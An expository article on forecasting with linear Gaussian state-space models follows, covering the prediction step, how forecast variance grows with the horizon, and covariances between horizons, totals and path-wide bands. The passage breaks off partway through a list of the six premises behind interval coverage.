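# Gaussian forecasts from linear transition models: the prediction step, the growth of uncertainty with the horizon, and the effect of a wrong model

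## States, beliefs and forecasts: the background

A Gaussian forecast from a linear transition model is a probability distribution for the future value of a quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, the level of a river or the output of an economy. A forecaster computes it from a description of the present value, including its uncertainty, and a rule for how the value changes from one period to the next. The forecaster seldom knows the present value exactly, because measurements contain errors and statistics arrive late, and the rule is not exact either. Both uncertainties carry over into the forecast. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the rule is linear, meaning that it multiplies by fixed coefficients and adds, two short formulas give the whole distribution for the next period. The forecaster can apply them again for later periods.

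The method belongs to a larger theory that engineers call filtering or state estimation. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) describes uses of this theory in satellite navigation, radar tracking, robotics, brain imaging and the study of infectious diseases.

### Mean, variance and the Gaussian distribution

The mean of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If E stands for "the average of" and μ for the mean of x, then

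Var[x] = E[(x − μ)²].

Variance is measured in squared units, so the variance of a length in centimetres is in square centimetres. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units and is easier to picture.

Covariance extends the idea to a pair of quantities. For x with mean μ and z with mean ν it is

Cov[x, z] = E[(x − μ)(z − ν)].

The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to be above their means together, negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below, and zero when they are independent. The covariance matrix of a list of quantities is a table with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances everywhere else.

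Almost everything about the spread of linear forecasts follows from two rules. Multiplying a quantity by a number a multiplies its variance by a². The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which is zero if the quantities are independent. For example, if two independent errors have standard deviations of 5 and 12, their sum has a standard deviation of 13, not 17, because 25 + 144 = 169.

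The Gaussian distribution, also called the normal distribution, has the density

p(x) = (1/√(2πP)) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2P)),

where μ is the mean and P the variance. These two numbers fix the curve completely, so a forecaster who can track them can track the whole distribution. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% lies within 1.96 standard deviations. The usual 95% interval is therefore

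μ ± 1.96 √P.

The factor 1.96 comes from the Gaussian distribution. For a distribution of another shape, the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean may contain more or less than 95% of the probability.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. If it rains on 30% of days and is both rainy and windy on 12%, the probability of wind given rain is 0.12/0.30, or 40%. A vertical bar stands for "given", so p(x | y) is the distribution of x once y is known. Bayes' rule reverses the condition: p(x | y) is proportional to p(y | x) p(x). A forecaster who knows p(x) and how likely a reading y is for each possible value of x can use the rule to calculate the distribution of x given that reading.

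### The state and how it changes

The state of a system, written x, is the set of quantities that, together with the rule of change, contain all the past information relevant to the future. This is the Markov property: given the present state, the past adds nothing to the forecast. In symbols,

p(next state | present state, all earlier states) = p(next state | present state).

Whether the Markov property holds depends on what the forecaster puts into the state. A car's position is not enough, because two cars at the same spot may be heading in opposite directions, and knowing where each was a second ago would improve the forecast. Once the state includes velocity, the earlier position adds little. Särkkä and Svensson use such a state for a car on a plane, with two coordinates of position and two of velocity, and they remark that the Markov restriction is milder than it first appears. Similarly,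 if next month's value of an economic series depends on the last two months, the state can include both months' values.

The transition model is the rule that carries the state forward by one period:

next state = A x + d + w.

Here A is a coefficient, or a matrix if the state has several parts; d is a constant; and w is the process noise, a random disturbance with mean zero and variance Q. The basic theory assumes that w is Gaussian and independent of the present state and of earlier disturbances. Few of the systems modelled this way are inherently random. Modellers mostly use the noise to represent what they do not know about the dynamics, as Särkkä and Svensson explain. For a spacecraft, that might be irregular drag or small errors in the gravity model.

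A measurement follows an equation of its own,

y = C x + v,

in which C picks out the part of the state that the instrument responds to, and v is the observation noise, with mean zero and variance R. In the car example C selects the two position coordinates and leaves out the velocities, which the forecaster has to infer. The two noises act differently. Process noise changes the state itself, so a gust that pushes an aircraft off course leaves it off course. Observation noise spoils one reading and leaves the aircraft where it was.

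The belief is the forecaster's probability distribution for the present state, here Gaussian with mean μ and variance P (a covariance matrix when the state has several parts). Probability has its Bayesian sense: it measures how certain someone is about a single case, such as where this aircraft is now, and need not be a frequency over many repetitions. Because of the Markov property, a forecaster who cannot see the state directly needs past measurements only for what they reveal about the present state, and can discard them once the belief includes that information.

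The horizon k is the number of periods ahead that the forecaster looks, and the predictive distribution is the forecast distribution of the state or a measurement at that horizon. The forecaster can use it to calculate a prediction interval, a range stated to contain the future value with a given probability, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A forecaster who issues 200 separate 95% intervals should find about 190 of the outcomes inside them; if only 150 are, the coverage is 75%. In practice, coverage calculated from recorded outcomes often differs from the probability stated by the forecaster on the basis of the model.

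### Filtering, smoothing and prediction

In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman (1960) distinguished three tasks by when the state to be estimated occurs relative to the latest measurement. Filtering estimates the state at the time of the latest measurement, using all measurements up to then. Smoothing estimates an earlier state with the help of measurements made after it, as when investigators reconstruct an aircraft's path from the complete radar record. Prediction estimates a state after the latest measurement.

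A filter produces the present belief by combining a forecast with a new measurement. Suppose that the forecast for the current state has mean m and variance V, and that the instrument measures the state directly with noise variance R. When the reading y arrives, the filter moves the estimate from m towards y by a fraction K = V/(V + R), called the gain. The new mean is μ = m + K(y − m) and the new variance is P = (1 − K)V. The gain is near 1 when V is much larger than R, so the estimate follows the reading, and near 0 when V is much smaller than R, so the estimate stays close to the forecast. The new variance is smaller than both V and R because the estimate combines information from both sources. In a simulation of the car, Särkkä and Svensson found a root mean squared position error of 0.77 for the raw measurements and 0.43 for the filter.

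The filter then forecasts one period ahead and, when the next reading arrives, repeats the weighing. After the last measurement, prediction repeats only the forecasting step, so no new reading corrects a mistaken estimate.

### From Wiener to Kalman

Revising an estimate as observations come in is an old idea. Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a way to do this for least-squares calculations while helping astronomers locate the asteroid Ceres. The unknowns in his problem were constants, as Kailath (1974) points out in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*. Forecasting a quantity that keeps changing at random needed a theory of random processes, which came only in the twentieth century.

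The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave a thorough treatment of prediction for stationary processes, whose statistical properties do not change over time, but paid little attention to explicit formulas for the predictor. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener needed such formulas because he was working on anti-aircraft fire, and a gunner must aim at the place the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. He had a solution by 1942, and it appeared in the open literature in 1949. It gave the linear predictor with the least mean squared error for a single stationary signal mixed with stationary noise and observed over an unlimited past.

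These conditions were hard to meet in the late 1950s, when engineers began to compute the orbits of satellites. Each pass over a tracking station added more data, and every observation had several components. Kailath recounts that the existing extensions of Wiener's method were complicated, awkward to update as the record grew, and poorly suited to several measurements at once. Peter Swerling was among the first to use recursive formulas for computing orbits, and he published some in 1958. These formulas update the last estimate instead of starting again from the full record.

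In the Soviet Union, Ruslan Stratonovich used conditional probability. Stratonovich (1960), in *Conditional Markov Processes*, derived one set of equations for the probabilities at the end of the observation interval, which change as the interval lengthens, and another for the probabilities inside it. The first set is now called filtering and the second smoothing. His approach did not require linearity, and he and H. J. Kushner began the study of nonlinear filtering, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic processes, filtering of*. In 1960 Stratonovich also derived the equations now named after Kalman, independently of Kalman, by working out the linearised case.

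Kalman combined two known ideas. The state-transition method describes a system by its present state and a rule for the next one. The geometric view of estimation identifies the best linear estimate as the one whose error is uncorrelated with every measurement. Kalman modelled the signal as the output of a linear system driven by noise, whereas Wiener's theory started from the signal's covariances at different times. The result was a short routine that a digital computer could run step by step. By the geometric argument, the filter is the best linear estimator when the variances are known, even if the noise is not Gaussian. Under the Gaussian assumption, the mean and variance specify the complete probability distribution.

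An important gain for forecasting was that signals no longer had to be stationary. Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, named stationarity as one of the chief assumptions of Wiener's original theory and replaced it with a weaker one, that measurement starts at a definite time, when the covariance of the state is known. Their theory therefore also covers signals whose variance grows without limit, such as a quantity that drifts and has no normal level to return to. Under certain technical conditions, the filter's error variance still settles at a finite value, which Kailath called striking. This result depends on a continuing supply of measurements, which a forecaster looking several periods ahead does not have.

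### The running example

From here on, the example is a single number, so every matrix is an ordinary coefficient. A forecaster believes the quantity is now about 100, with variance P = 9. The standard deviation is therefore 3, and the 95% interval for the current value is 100 ± 5.88, or 94.12 to 105.88.

The process noise has variance Q = 16, so a typical disturbance in one period is about 4 units in either direction. The instrument measures the quantity itself (C = 1), with observation noise of variance R = 24, or a standard deviation of about 4.9. All the distributions are Gaussian, and the error in the current belief, the future disturbances and the future measurement errors are independent of one another.

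The belief has a variance of 9, compared with 24 for a single reading, because it combines several pieces of information. For example, the forecast for the current period might have been 97, with variance 36, and the forecaster might then have taken two independent readings that averaged 101. Averaging the readings halves the noise variance from 24 to 12. The gain is then 36/(36 + 12) = 0.75, so the estimate moves three quarters of the way from 97 to 101 and its variance falls to 0.25 × 36 = 9.

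By the Markov property, the forecast depends on the past only through the present belief, so any other history that led to the same mean and variance would give the same forecast. The coefficient A and the constant d still have to be specified, because the same belief and noise lead to very different forecasts under different rules of change.

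## The forecast one step ahead

If the forecaster knew the present state x exactly, the transition model alone would give a Gaussian forecast for the next state, with mean Ax + d and variance Q. But the belief spreads probability over many values of x, and each value leads to a different forecast. The one-step predictive distribution is the average of these forecasts, each weighted by the probability of the value of x it starts from.

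### Averaging over the present state

The averaging is easiest to follow when the state can take only a few values. One of the examples in Särkkä and Svensson is a communication channel that switches at random between a regime with few transmission errors and a regime with many. Call them quiet and noisy. Suppose that a quiet channel has a 10% chance of being noisy in the next period, that a noisy channel has a 70% chance of staying noisy, and that an engineer gives an 80% probability to the channel being quiet now. The channel can end up noisy by being quiet now and switching, or by being noisy now and staying so. The engineer adds the probabilities of these two routes:

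0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22.

The forecast is therefore a 22% chance that the channel will be noisy at the next step and a 78% chance that it will be quiet. Most of the 22% comes from the possibility that the channel is already noisy, even though the engineer thinks it is probably quiet now. An engineer who assumed that the channel was quiet would have forecast only a 10% chance that it would be noisy at the next step.

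When the state can take any value on a line, an integral replaces the sum. With x′ for the next state,

p(x′) = ∫ p(x′ | x) p(x) dx.

Here p(x) is the belief and p(x′ | x) is the transition model. Mathematicians call this equation the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, after Kolmogorov and the British mathematician Sydney Chapman, who derived it independently. Särkkä (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. Given the past measurements, the joint probability of x and x′ is the probability of x multiplied by the probability of x′ given x and those measurements. By the Markov property, x′ does not depend on the measurements once x is known, so the second factor is the transition model. Integrating over x then yields the distribution of x′ given the measurements.

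The equation holds for nonlinear rules too, but the integral then rarely has an exact formula. With a linear rule, a Gaussian belief and independent Gaussian noise, the next state is Gaussian, with mean m and variance V:

m = Aμ + d, V = A²P + Q.

Because the result is Gaussian again, it can serve as the starting belief for a forecast of the period after that.

### Deriving the result by completing the square

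For a state that is a single number, the integral is

p(x′) = ∫ (1/√(2πQ)) exp(−(x′ − Ax − d)²/(2Q)) × (1/√(2πP)) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2P)) dx.

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the task is to simplify a sum of two squares. Let e = x − μ be the error in the belief, and let r = x′ − (Aμ + d) be the distance of the next state from its forecast mean. Then x′ − Ax − d equals r − Ae, and the combined exponent is −½ times

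(r − Ae)²/Q + e²/P.

This is a quadratic expression in e. Completing the square, with V = A²P + Q, turns it into

(V/(PQ)) (e − APr/V)² + r²/V.

When multiplied out, both expressions have the coefficients A²/Q + 1/P for e², −2A/Q for re, and 1/Q for r², so they are equal.

Only the squared bracket now contains e. As a function of e it has the shape of a Gaussian with variance PQ/V, so it integrates to √(2πPQ/V) whatever the value of r. Multiplying this by the constants at the front of the integral, which come to 1/(2π√(PQ)), gives 1/√(2πV). What remains is

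p(x′) = (1/√(2πV)) exp(−r²/(2V)),

which is the Gaussian density with mean Aμ + d and variance V.

The bracket that drops out describes what the forecaster would believe about the present state after learning the next one, which is a simple case of smoothing. In the running example, with A = 1 and d = 0, P is 9, Q is 16 and V is 25. If the next value turned out to be 5 units above its forecast, the best estimate of e would be 9 × 5/25 = 1.8. The forecaster would attribute 1.8 units of the surprise to error in the estimate of the present state and the other 3.2 to the disturbance.

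### Deriving it from means and variances

Atanasov, in *Lecture 9*, carries out the integral with matrices and then gives what he calls the easy version, which needs no integral. It starts from the equation x′ = Ax + d + w. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and w averages zero, so the mean of x′ is Aμ + d. The deviation from this mean is A(x − μ) + w, and its square is

A²(x − μ)² + 2A(x − μ)w + w².

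The first term averages A²P and the last averages Q. The middle term averages zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the present state. The variance is therefore A²P + Q.

The forecast is Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian quantity by A and adding d only stretches and moves the curve, so Ax + d is Gaussian, and the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian. Most distributions do not keep their shape when independent quantities are added. For example, every face of a die is equally likely, but with two dice a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2.

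The easier derivation relies on the fact that sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, and the proof of that fact is essentially the harder derivation's calculation by completing the square. But the easier derivation also covers the cases P = 0 and Q = 0, where the integral as written would divide by zero.

### What the two variance terms mean

The term A²P is the uncertainty about the present, carried forward by the rule of change. It is a quarter of P when A is 0.5 and four times P when A is 2. The term Q is the uncertainty added by the disturbance in the coming period. The constant d affects only the mean, because it moves every possible outcome by the same amount.

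Ecologists divide forecast uncertainty in a similar way. Michael Dietze's *Prediction in ecology* derives a general framework for separating its sources, and the conference abstract *On the nature of prediction in ecology* lists five components: endogenous uncertainty, exogenous uncertainty, parameter uncertainty, parameter variability and process error. A²P corresponds to endogenous uncertainty, which comes from the system's present state, and Q corresponds to process error. The one-step formula leaves out the other three because it treats the coefficients and any outside influences as known.

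In the running example with A = 1 and d = 0, the forecast has mean 100 and variance 9 + 16 = 25. The standard deviations of 3 and 4 therefore combine to 5, and the 95% interval is 100 ± 9.8, or 90.2 to 109.8. Adding the standard deviations would give 7, which would be correct only if the two errors always rose and fell together. Independent errors give a smaller standard deviation because they sometimes partly cancel. For example, suppose one error is +3 or −3 and the other is independently +4 or −4, each with equal probability. The total is then equally likely to be +7, +1, −1 or −7, and the average of its square is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25.

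Because the variances add, the larger source of error dominates. If better instruments halved the standard deviation of the belief from 3 to 1.5, the standard deviation of the forecast would fall only from 5 to about 4.3, and even perfect knowledge of the present state would reduce it only to 4.

The choice of Q also affects the filter, because the forecast variance V helps set the gain for the next measurement. According to the tutorial *Covariance Extrapolation Equation*, the filter lags behind the true state if Q is too small, and it follows the measurements closely and produces noisy estimates if Q is too large.

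### Several quantities at once: position and velocity

For a state with several parts, μ and d are lists of numbers, A is a matrix, and the formulas become

m = Aμ + d, V = APAᵀ + Q.

Aᵀ is the transpose of A, which is A with its rows and columns exchanged. If e is the column of errors in the belief, P is the average of eeᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of errors. The rule of change turns e into Ae, and the average of (Ae)(Ae)ᵀ is APAᵀ. A appears twice because it multiplies e in both factors of the product, which is also why a single coefficient appears squared.

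Take a vehicle on a straight road, with one-second periods. The forecaster believes that it is at 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and that its velocity is 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second. The two errors are independent. Over one second the position increases by the velocity, and the velocity stays the same apart from noise. With position first, and a semicolon between the rows of a matrix,

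A = [1 1; 0 1], P = [4 0; 0 9].

The forecast mean is 60 metres and 10 metres per second. Before any process noise, the covariance matrix of the forecast is

APAᵀ = [13 9; 9 9].

The variance of the position rises from 4 to 13. The extra 9 comes from the velocity, because an error of 3 metres per second becomes an error of 3 metres after one second. The standard deviation of the position therefore grows from 2 to 3.6 metres, although nothing has disturbed the vehicle.

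The forecast also has a covariance of 9 between position and velocity, which were uncorrelated in the belief. If the vehicle is moving faster than the forecaster thinks, it will also be further along the road than forecast, so the two forecast errors tend to have the same sign.

The noise can link position and velocity in the same way. The tutorial describes a discrete noise model in which a random acceleration stays constant during each period and takes a new value in the next. Over one second an acceleration of a changes the velocity by a and the position by a/2. If a has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second squared, the velocity noise has variance 4, the position noise has variance 1, and their covariance is 2. The complete forecast is then

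V = [13 9; 9 9] + [1 2; 2 4] = [14 11; 11 13],

with standard deviations of about 3.7 metres and 3.6 metres per second. In their car model, Särkkä and Svensson let the acceleration fluctuate continuously instead. For the same velocity noise, that would raise the variance of the position noise from 1 to 4/3, which makes little difference here.

The covariance lets a filter correct its velocity estimate using an instrument that measures only position. Suppose the next position reading has a noise variance of 8 and is 4 metres beyond the forecast. The filter multiplies this difference by 11/(14 + 8) = 0.5 and so raises the velocity estimate by 2 metres per second.

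The forecast position variance also depends on the covariance between position and velocity in the current belief. Before process noise is added, the new position variance is the old one plus the velocity variance plus twice this covariance. If the covariance were −3 instead of 0, the position variance would rise from 4 to only 7, because errors in position and velocity would tend to offset each other.

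### Forecasting the state and forecasting the measurement

The formulas so far describe the next state. To predict the next reading, y′ = Cx′ + v, a forecaster must also include the observation noise v. The reading has mean Cm and variance C²V + R, or CVCᵀ + R in matrix form. In the running example, C is 1 and R is 24, so the next reading has variance 25 + 24 = 49 and a standard deviation of 7. Its 95% interval is 100 ± 13.72, compared with 100 ± 9.8 for the state.

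The appropriate interval depends on the question. An air-traffic controller keeping two aircraft apart needs intervals for their true positions (the state), which don't include the radar's error at the next sweep. A forecaster checking past intervals against recorded measurements needs the wider intervals for readings, because each reading contains observation noise. If the forecaster used the state intervals for this check, only about 84% of the readings would fall inside, even with a perfect model. Intervals for readings would contain the true state about 99% of the time, so they would seem too wide if the forecaster checked them against the state.

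The innovation is the difference between a reading and its forecast, and Atanasov shows that its variance is the same CVCᵀ + R. In the running example this variance is 49, the denominator of the gain 25/49, so the gain is the share of the variance that comes from uncertainty about the state.

### Treating the present state as known

A common shortcut, the plug-in forecast, puts the best estimate of the present state into the transition model as if it were exact. The mean is still Aμ + d, but the variance is only Q because the shortcut omits the term A²P. In the running example, the variance is 16 instead of 25, and the stated 95% interval is 100 ± 7.84.

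The true standard deviation is 5, so this interval contains the next state only about 88% of the time. The miss rate of about 12% is more than twice the stated 5%. The loss of coverage grows with the size of A²P relative to Q. If the variance of the belief were 48 instead of 9, the same interval would contain the next state only about 67% of the time.

In a linear model the shortcut does not affect the mean, so a forecaster who checks only the accuracy of the mean will not notice the mistake. The mistake matters when a decision depends on the chance of an extreme value. Anderson and Moore (1979) describe a research project in Tokyo that used a linear model to predict the concentrations of five air pollutants. Such predictions were meant to be used to limit or close down an industrial process when levels were likely to pass a threshold. Suppose the running example were a pollution level with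 a threshold of 108. The full forecast gives a 5.5% probability that the next level will exceed the threshold, and the plug-in forecast gives 2.3%. An official who acts when the risk exceeds 5% would act on the full forecast but not on the plug-in forecast.

### Which assumptions the result needs

The derivation from means and variances uses the Gaussian assumption only at the end, to establish the shape. The formulas for m and V are therefore valid, as Anderson and Moore point out, for a belief and noise of any shape, provided that their means and variances are finite. (Some distributions have no finite variance, such as Student's t-distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom.)

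The Gaussian assumption is not essential, although many users believe it is. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, collected twelve quotations from the technical literature that could lead a newcomer to think that the Kalman filter works only with Gaussian errors. They argue that this belief has led engineers to reject the filter in favour of more complicated or improvised methods. They also observe that forecasters seldom know a variance exactly, and that the theory of means and variances can work with an upper bound. In the one-step formula, if P and Q are at least as large as their true values, so is V.

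If the distribution is not Gaussian, however, the mean and variance alone do not give exact probabilities. Uhlmann and Julier give the example of the probability that an estimated position is within one metre of the truth. Suppose that the disturbance in the running example is always either +4 or −4, with equal probability. Its variance is still 16, and the forecast still has mean 100 and variance 25, but the distribution now has two humps, one on each side of 100. About 63% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for a Gaussian, and the nominal 95% interval contains about 97%. Chebyshev's inequality still guarantees that at least 74% of any distribution with a finite variance lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, but this is much weaker than the 95% for a Gaussian.

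Correlation between the noise and the present state changes the variance itself. The middle term in the squared deviation then no longer averages zero, and

V = A²P + Q + 2A Cov[x, w].

If the correlation in the running example were 0.5, the covariance would be 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6, and the variance would be 37 instead of 25. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance would be 13. A positive correlation can arise when disturbances persist. If an unexpected wind pushed an aircraft east in the last period and is still blowing, the aircraft is probably further east than the forecaster believes, and the next disturbance will probably push it east again. The usual remedy is to add the persistent influence to the state, so that the remaining noise is independent. The Tokyo researchers tried something similar by adding earlier pollution levels to their state, aiming to make the model's errors independent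 across periods.

The formula for V also doesn't include the estimate μ or any measurement. It uses only P, A and Q, and P follows from earlier variances. Särkkä notes that an engineer can therefore compute all the filter's gains in advance and store them. Designers can also calculate how accurate a proposed set of instruments would be before anyone builds them.

It also means that a surprise does not widen the next forecast. In the running example, if the next reading is 100, exactly as forecast, the filter leaves the estimate at 100 and reduces the variance from 25 to 24 × 25/49, or about 12.2. If the reading is 120, nearly three standard deviations from its forecast, the estimate moves to about 110.2, but the variance is again 12.2. Anderson and Moore describe this independence from the measured value as a special property of the Gaussian case that cannot be expected of other distributions.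 A person who saw a reading of 120 might begin to doubt the model. The formula does not account for that doubt because it takes A, Q and R as correct, so the forecast for the following period has the same variance after either reading.

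## The forecast several steps ahead

To forecast two periods ahead, the forecaster treats the one-step forecast as a new starting belief and applies the same formulas again. Let mₖ and Pₖ stand for the mean and variance of the state k periods ahead, with m₀ = μ and P₀ = P. Then

mₖ₊₁ = Amₖ + d, Pₖ₊₁ = APₖAᵀ + Q.

Forecasters call the result a chained, or iterated, forecast. In the running example with A = 1 and d = 0, the mean stays at 100 and the variance rises by 16 each period, from 9 now to 25, then 41. After ten periods it is 169, which gives a standard deviation of 13 and a 95% interval of 100 ± 25.5.

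### Why the one-step formula can be repeated

The one-step formula applies when the starting distribution is Gaussian and the disturbance is independent of the starting state. The second step starts from the one-step forecast, which is Gaussian. The state in period 1 depends only on the present state and the first disturbance. The second disturbance is independent of both, so it is also independent of the state in period 1. The formula therefore applies to the second step and, by the same reasoning, to every later step.

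A Kalman filter makes the same calculation when a reading is missing. It keeps the forecast as its estimate for that period, according to MathWorks' documentation for its *forecast* function. A ten-step forecast is equivalent to running the filter through ten missing readings.

Observation noise does not change the state, so it does not accumulate. To predict a reading k periods ahead, the forecaster adds the noise variance once, at the end, so the variance of the predicted reading is CPₖCᵀ + R. In the running example, observation noise makes up 49% of the variance for the next reading but only 12% for the tenth.

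### The k-step formula

Writing the steps out in full shows where the variance comes from. Let x₀ be the present state and w₁, w₂, … the coming disturbances. After two periods the state is

x₂ = A(Ax₀ + d + w₁) + d + w₂ = A²x₀ + Ad + d + Aw₁ + w₂,

and after k periods it is

xₖ = Aᵏx₀ + (constant terms) + Aᵏ⁻¹w₁ + Aᵏ⁻²w₂ + … + Awₖ₋₁ + wₖ.

The random terms are independent, so their variances add:

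Pₖ = AᵏP(Aᵏ)ᵀ + Σ AʲQ(Aʲ)ᵀ, with the sum over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

The term AᵏP(Aᵏ)ᵀ is the forecaster's uncertainty about the present state, carried forward k steps. The sum is the uncertainty added by noise during those steps. The last disturbance contributes Q because no step follows it, the one before contributes AQAᵀ, and the first contributes Aᵏ⁻¹Q(Aᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ because it passes through k − 1 further steps. QuantEcon's online lecture *Linear State Space Models* derives the same sum for a forecaster who knows the present state exactly, in which case the first term is zero.

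The formula is easy to check for k = 2 when the state is a single number. Applying the one-step rule twice gives

P₂ = A²(A²P + Q) + Q = A⁴P + A²Q + Q,

as the formula requires. With A = 0.5, P = 9 and Q = 16, the step-by-step route gives 18.25 and then 20.5625. The three terms of the formula are 0.5625, 4 and 16, which have the same total.

For the vehicle on the straight road, the covariance matrix after two seconds is

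P₂ = [40 18; 18 9] + [9 6; 6 4] + [1 2; 2 4] = [50 26; 26 17].

The three matrices come from the present belief and the random accelerations in the first and second seconds, in that order. The earlier acceleration adds 9 to the variance of the position and the later one adds only 1, although both have the same standard deviation. The earlier one adds more because it also changes the vehicle's velocity at the start of the next second, so an acceleration of a moves the vehicle by a/2 in the first second and by a further a in the next.

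If the coefficients vary from period to period in a known way, products of the successive matrices replace the powers of A.

### How errors at different horizons are related

A forecast for ten periods contains ten distributions, but these alone do not describe how the periods are related. Let eⱼ = xⱼ − mⱼ be the error of the forecast for period j. By a later period k, the rule of change has turned this error into Aᵏ⁻ʲeⱼ and added disturbances that are independent of it. Multiplying eⱼ by the transpose of eₖ and averaging gives

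Cov[xⱼ, xₖ] = Pⱼ(Aᵏ⁻ʲ)ᵀ for j ≤ k.

In the running example with A = 1, the variance is 89 at five steps and 169 at ten, and the covariance between them is 89. The correlation is

89/√(89 × 169) ≈ 0.73.

The errors in the forecasts for periods 5 and 10 are correlated, even though the disturbances are independent, because both errors include the error in the present belief and the first five disturbances. If the forecaster learned that the quantity was exactly 110 in period 5, the forecast for period 10 would move from 100 to 110 and its variance would fall from 169 to 80.

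Every future state is a linear combination of the same independent Gaussian variables, so the future states are jointly Gaussian. Their means, variances and covariances determine the probability of any event along the path. QuantEcon gives the example of a quantity rising above one level before it falls below another.

Without the covariances, such questions have no single answer. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that two joint distributions can have the same distribution in every period but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. They surveyed recent time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained to forecast many kinds of series, and found that two-thirds produce only a single value or a separate distribution for each period. A linear Gaussian model determines the covariances through A, but a forecaster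 may have to calculate them. The MathWorks function, for example, returns a forecast and an error variance for each period.

### Totals over several periods

A company that orders stock for the next few months needs a forecast of total demand. The mean of a total is the sum of the separate means, but its variance includes every covariance. In the running example with A = 1, the total for the next two periods has variance

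25 + 41 + 2 × 25 = 116,

whereas adding only the two variances gives 66. The total equals 2x₀ + 2w₁ + w₂, so its variance is also 4 × 9 + 4 × 16 + 16, which confirms the result.

The gap widens over ten periods. For a random walk that starts from a known value, *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* (Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan, 2021) gives the variance of a total over L periods as Q × L(L + 1)(2L + 1)/6. With Q = 16 and L = 10 this is 6,160. Uncertainty about the starting value adds L²P = 900, so the variance is 7,060 and the 95% interval for the total is 1,000 ± 165. Adding up the ten variances would instead give 970 and an interval of 1,000 ± 61, which would contain the total only about 53% of the time. Inventory textbooks often recommend the even simpler rule of multiplying the one-step variance by the number of periods. Here that rule gives a variance of 250 and an interval that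 would contain the total about 29% of the time. Saoud and colleagues show that the rule is correct when demand varies independently around a known, constant mean.

If the forecaster has to estimate that mean, the rule fails even though the demands themselves are independent, because the same error in the estimate enters the forecast for every month. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, show that the error in the total then has variance

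Lσ² + L² Var(estimate),

where σ² is the variance of one month's demand. Suppose a company estimates the mean from the last four months and orders for the next six. The estimate has variance σ²/4, so the total has variance 6σ² + 9σ² = 15σ². Adding the six monthly error variances gives only half as much, 7.5σ². Prak and colleagues found that the usual methods can make safety stocks, the reserves held against unexpectedly high demand, up to 30% too low.

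Covariances can also reduce uncertainty. When A is negative, a high value tends to be followed by a low one, so errors in successive periods partly cancel in a total. The variance of a change between two periods is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. In the running example, the change from period 5 to period 10 has variance 169 + 89 − 2 × 89 = 80, which is less than the variance of either level because the error in the present belief drops out.

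Simulation avoids the algebra. The forecaster draws a present state from the belief, applies the rule with a random disturbance, and repeats this step on each result to the end of the path. Each path has its own total. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a textbook chapter, does this for six months of Australian gas production with 10,000 paths. The average total was 281.7, almost the same as the sum of the six point forecasts, and 95% of the totals lay between 254.1 and 311.4. The forecaster must carry each simulated state into the next period, because drawing every period independently from its own distribution would lose the covariances.

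### Bands for each period and bands for the whole path

Forecasters often draw the 95% intervals for successive periods as a widening band. Each interval contains its own period's value with 95% probability, but the probability that the whole path stays inside the band is lower, because the path could leave it in any period. *The Simulacrum* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to forecast time series, gives this as a reason to build separate bands for the path.

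The probability that ten 95% intervals all contain their values is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no path misses more than one interval, because the ten 5% risks then add up, and 95% if all ten misses always occur together. If the misses were independent, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the running example with A = 1, it is a little over 80%, because a path that has left the band tends to stay outside for a while. The average number of misses is half a miss per path, but among paths with at least one miss it is between two and three.

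Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, measured the effect in simulations. In one simulation, each value depended on the previous two, and the forecaster estimated the model from 400 observations. A band made up of a separate 90% interval for each period contained the whole path 65% of the time over 6 periods, 47% over 12 and 25% over 24.

To build a band for the whole path, a forecaster can simulate many paths, divide each error by the standard deviation for its period, and record the largest absolute value on each path. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96. In the running example it is about 2.5, so the band at ten steps is roughly 100 ± 33 instead of 100 ± 25.5. A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the ten periods and uses a 99.5% interval for each. It needs no covariances, but it gives a wider band, 100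 ± 36.5 at ten steps, because it allows for the worst case, in which misses never coincide.

Jorda and Marcellino (2010) proposed a path region based on the joint distribution of the errors and a method by the statistician Henry Scheffé. In Wolf and Wunderli's simulations, a corrected version of this region sometimes contained fewer than half of the 24-period paths, although its stated coverage was 90%. Wolf and Wunderli's own bands, which use the largest standardised error, stayed close to 90%. However, they were wider than the separate intervals, with an average width over 24 periods of 11.1 compared with 6.6 in the simulation above. Wolf and Wunderli also offer a narrower band for users who can accept a path that falls outside it in one or two periods.

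The appropriate band depends on the decision. Someone who will sell an asset in period 10 needs only the interval for that period, while a dam manager who must keep the water below a limit all week needs a band for the whole path.

### Why the stated coverage should hold at every horizon

The argument that a 95% interval has 95% coverage, however far ahead it looks, has six premises:

1. The present belief is correct: given what the forecaster knows, the present state is Gaussian with mean μ and variance P.
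2. The transition is linear.
3. The forecaster knows its coefficients, A and d.
4. The process noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a known variance Q.
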